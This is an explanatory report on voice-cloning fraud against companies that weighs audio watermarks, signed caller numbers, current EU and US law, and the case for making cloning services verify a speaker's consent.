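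To trace a clip to an account, a service needs a watermark that also carries an account number. *MARC* (2026) therefore tests whether the detector reads the message correctly, as well as whether it detects the watermark. Numbering a million accounts takes 20 bits (2²⁰ is just over a million). If each bit had a 95 per cent chance of surviving a phone call, an invented figure, all 20 would survive only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the clip were long enough to repeat the number three times, the detector could take a majority vote on each bit, raising the chance to 86 per cent. A ten-second voicemail may therefore be long enough to show that a machine generated the voice, but too short to identify the account.

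*LambdaMark* (2026) describes a watermark that survived every removal attack the researchers tried. It also carried over into models fine-tuned (trained further) on marked recordings. A company could add such a watermark to its chief executive's published speeches so that a clone made from them would carry it. But many cloning services copy a voice from a short sample without further training, so the result for fine-tuned models may not apply to them.

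Watermarks have two other limits when investigating a payment fraud. Each company's detector normally finds only that company's watermark, so an investigator may have to try several detectors. And if nobody recorded the call, there is no audio to check.

Investigators had plenty of recordings in the best-known case of tracing a cloned voice. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that the security company Pindrop cleaned up a recording, which ElevenLabs' detector rated an 84 per cent match with the company's technology. ElevenLabs banned the account, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. A fraudster who makes one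 call to one payments manager leaves investigators much less audio to analyse.

### Signed caller numbers

Fraudsters can make a phone display a number that isn't theirs. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards used mainly in North America, makes this harder. The caller's carrier attaches a digital signature to the call with the calling number, the number dialled and the time. The receiving carrier checks the signature before the phone rings. The signature also carries one of three grades:

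- **A** means that the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- **B** means that the carrier knows the customer but can't confirm the number.
- **C** means that the carrier knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

Compression does not affect the signature, which travels separately from the sound, but older telephone equipment drops it. A fraudster who legitimately rents a number can also get an A, because the grade does not verify the caller's voice or the name they give. The signature does not help when the employee makes the call, as Scoular's controller did and as the New York group allegedly told its targets to do.

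American rules give carriers some reason to act against illegal automated calls (robocalls). Carriers must describe their efforts to stop these calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Since February 2026, a carrier that files false information faces a base fine of $10,000, according to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026). Removal from the database is a heavier penalty, because other carriers must then refuse the company's calls. The FCC removed 13 companies in one round in early 2024.

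These rules are designed for people who make millions of calls. A group that phones five companies a day would not stand out.

Fraudsters used WhatsApp for their first messages at Fideuram and Ferrari, and for the LastPass attempt. Calls inside the app have no STIR/SHAKEN signature, and end-to-end encryption prevents the company from listening to them. The company can still see that an account is new, is registered abroad and has never contacted the recipient before. A prominent warning on the first call from such an account would barely inconvenience honest users. It would not help against a hijacked account that the employee already trusts.

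### The law in December 2026

| Rule | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU: mark synthetic audio | Companies that provide the generator | In force since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU: disclose deepfakes | People who use them in their work | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| US: get consent before calling with an AI voice | Callers | In force since February 2024 |
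| US: no posing as a government or business | Impersonators | In force since 2024 |
| Tennessee: ELVIS Act | Makers of some cloning tools, among others | In force since 2024 |
| Washington State: no forged voice or likeness without consent | Users of the forgery | In force since 11 June 2026 |
| US: NO FAKES Act | People and companies that make or distribute unauthorised replicas | Bill; a Senate committee approved it in June 2026 |
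| US: no posing as a private individual | Impersonators, and possibly their suppliers | Proposed in 2024, then stalled |
| US: disclose AI voices during calls | Callers | Proposed in August 2024 |
| UK: legal ownership of one's own voice | AI developers | Campaign demand |

None of the laws in force in this table requires a cloning service to check consent before it copies a voice.

#### Law in force

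The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the audio itself. Its requirement to mark generated audio now applies to every generator on the EU market, after a short delay for older ones (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The law firm Cobalt explains that the mark can be a watermark or metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the sound. A phone call transmits only the sound, so metadata alone would not protect a payments manager. The Act requires marks to be robust, but only as far as this is technically feasible. It also covers open-weight generators, though anyone who runs one can usually remove the marking step.

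In 2024, the US FCC ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use them therefore need consent from the people they call, and telemarketers need it in writing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI-generated voices* (2024). The ruling suits mass calling better than corporate fraud because the Act's limits on artificial voices mostly protect mobiles and home lines, so they may not cover a call to a desk phone in an accounts department.

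The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, bans impersonating a government or a business. The ban covers a business's officers, so a scammer who poses as a chief executive already breaks it. A stalled proposal to ban impersonating individuals would matter more to families, who get calls from scammers posing as grandchildren. It would also cover companies that supply a service when they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use it for impersonation. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the FTC to resume work on the proposal.

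Tennessee's ELVIS Act is the clearest law on toolmakers. It allows lawsuits against anyone who offers a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to reproduce a particular person's voice or likeness without consent, according to Byte Back (2026). A general cloning service can reply that most of its customers copy their own voices, but its advertising could weaken that defence. Claburn reports in The Register that PlayHT and Speechify both suggested pranks as a use for their products. The law mainly protects the person whose voice was copied, so a company that paid a fraudster would struggle to sue under it.

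Brookman argues that existing federal law makes careless cloning services liable. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh it. In 2009 the FTC won a case against Qchex, a service that let customers print cheques on any bank account without verifying that the account was theirs. A service that clones a stranger's voice after the customer merely ticks a box claiming permission looks similar.

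The third part of the test is the weak point. Brookman says cloning tools have few good uses, but earlier in the same testimony he says they have many, including dubbing and narration. He cites no case against a cloning company. His nearest example is Rytr, whose software wrote fake reviews on request. The FTC acted against Rytr in 2024 but set its order aside in December 2025, which suggests it has little interest in such cases now.

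#### Proposals

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and face. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The bill may still do little about cloning services. Brookman complained in 2025 that it exempted toolmakers in all but the narrowest circumstances and would override many state laws. If the final version does both, it could leave Tennessee residents with less protection against toolmakers than they have now.

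More than 80 performers have asked the British prime minister for a similar right, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The campaign, Save Our Voices Now, also wants AI developers to have to prove that a speaker consented, instead of speakers having to prove that they didn't.

### Whether consent checks should be compulsory

Like language-model providers, cloning services have weak reasons to prevent fraud against people who aren't their customers. A service that voluntarily adds a check may also lose business to a rival that only asks users to tick a box. A law requiring the check would remove that disadvantage. The check is practical, since Microsoft and Descript already use one and Speechify has switched to one. Unlike a watermark or a detector, it doesn't depend on anyone recording or analysing a call over a bad phone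 line.

Opponents reply that fraudsters can switch to an open-weight model, as they can for research and writing. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told The Register that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. Her argument is reasonable for frauds by people with little money or skill, such as many of those who phone grandparents. How much a compulsory check would protect businesses depends on how many of the frauds against them use commercial voice-cloning services, which nobody knows. Victims could help to find out by sending fraudulent voicemails to the main services, which could use their detectors to identify the ones they had produced. If they had produced hardly any, a compulsory check would do little to protect finance departments.

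ElevenLabs says its technology restores voices to people who have lost them through accident or illness. Applying Microsoft's rule to everyone would exclude patients who can no longer speak, because they cannot read out a consent statement. People who expect to lose their voice can record the statement in advance. For the others, the law could allow a supervised process in which a hospital or speech therapist confirms the patient's identity and wishes. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising cloning instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. Supervision costs more, and someone other than the patient should pay for it.

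Dubbing is easier to accommodate. An actor under contract can record one statement when signing, which takes about a minute. The check would be an obstacle for a broadcaster that wants to translate a foreign politician's speech in the politician's own voice, because the politician may refuse to record the statement. The broadcaster could instead use an ordinary synthetic voice or a human interpreter, as news programmes have done for decades. That loss is small compared with the harm of letting anyone who ticks a consent box clone a finance director's voice.
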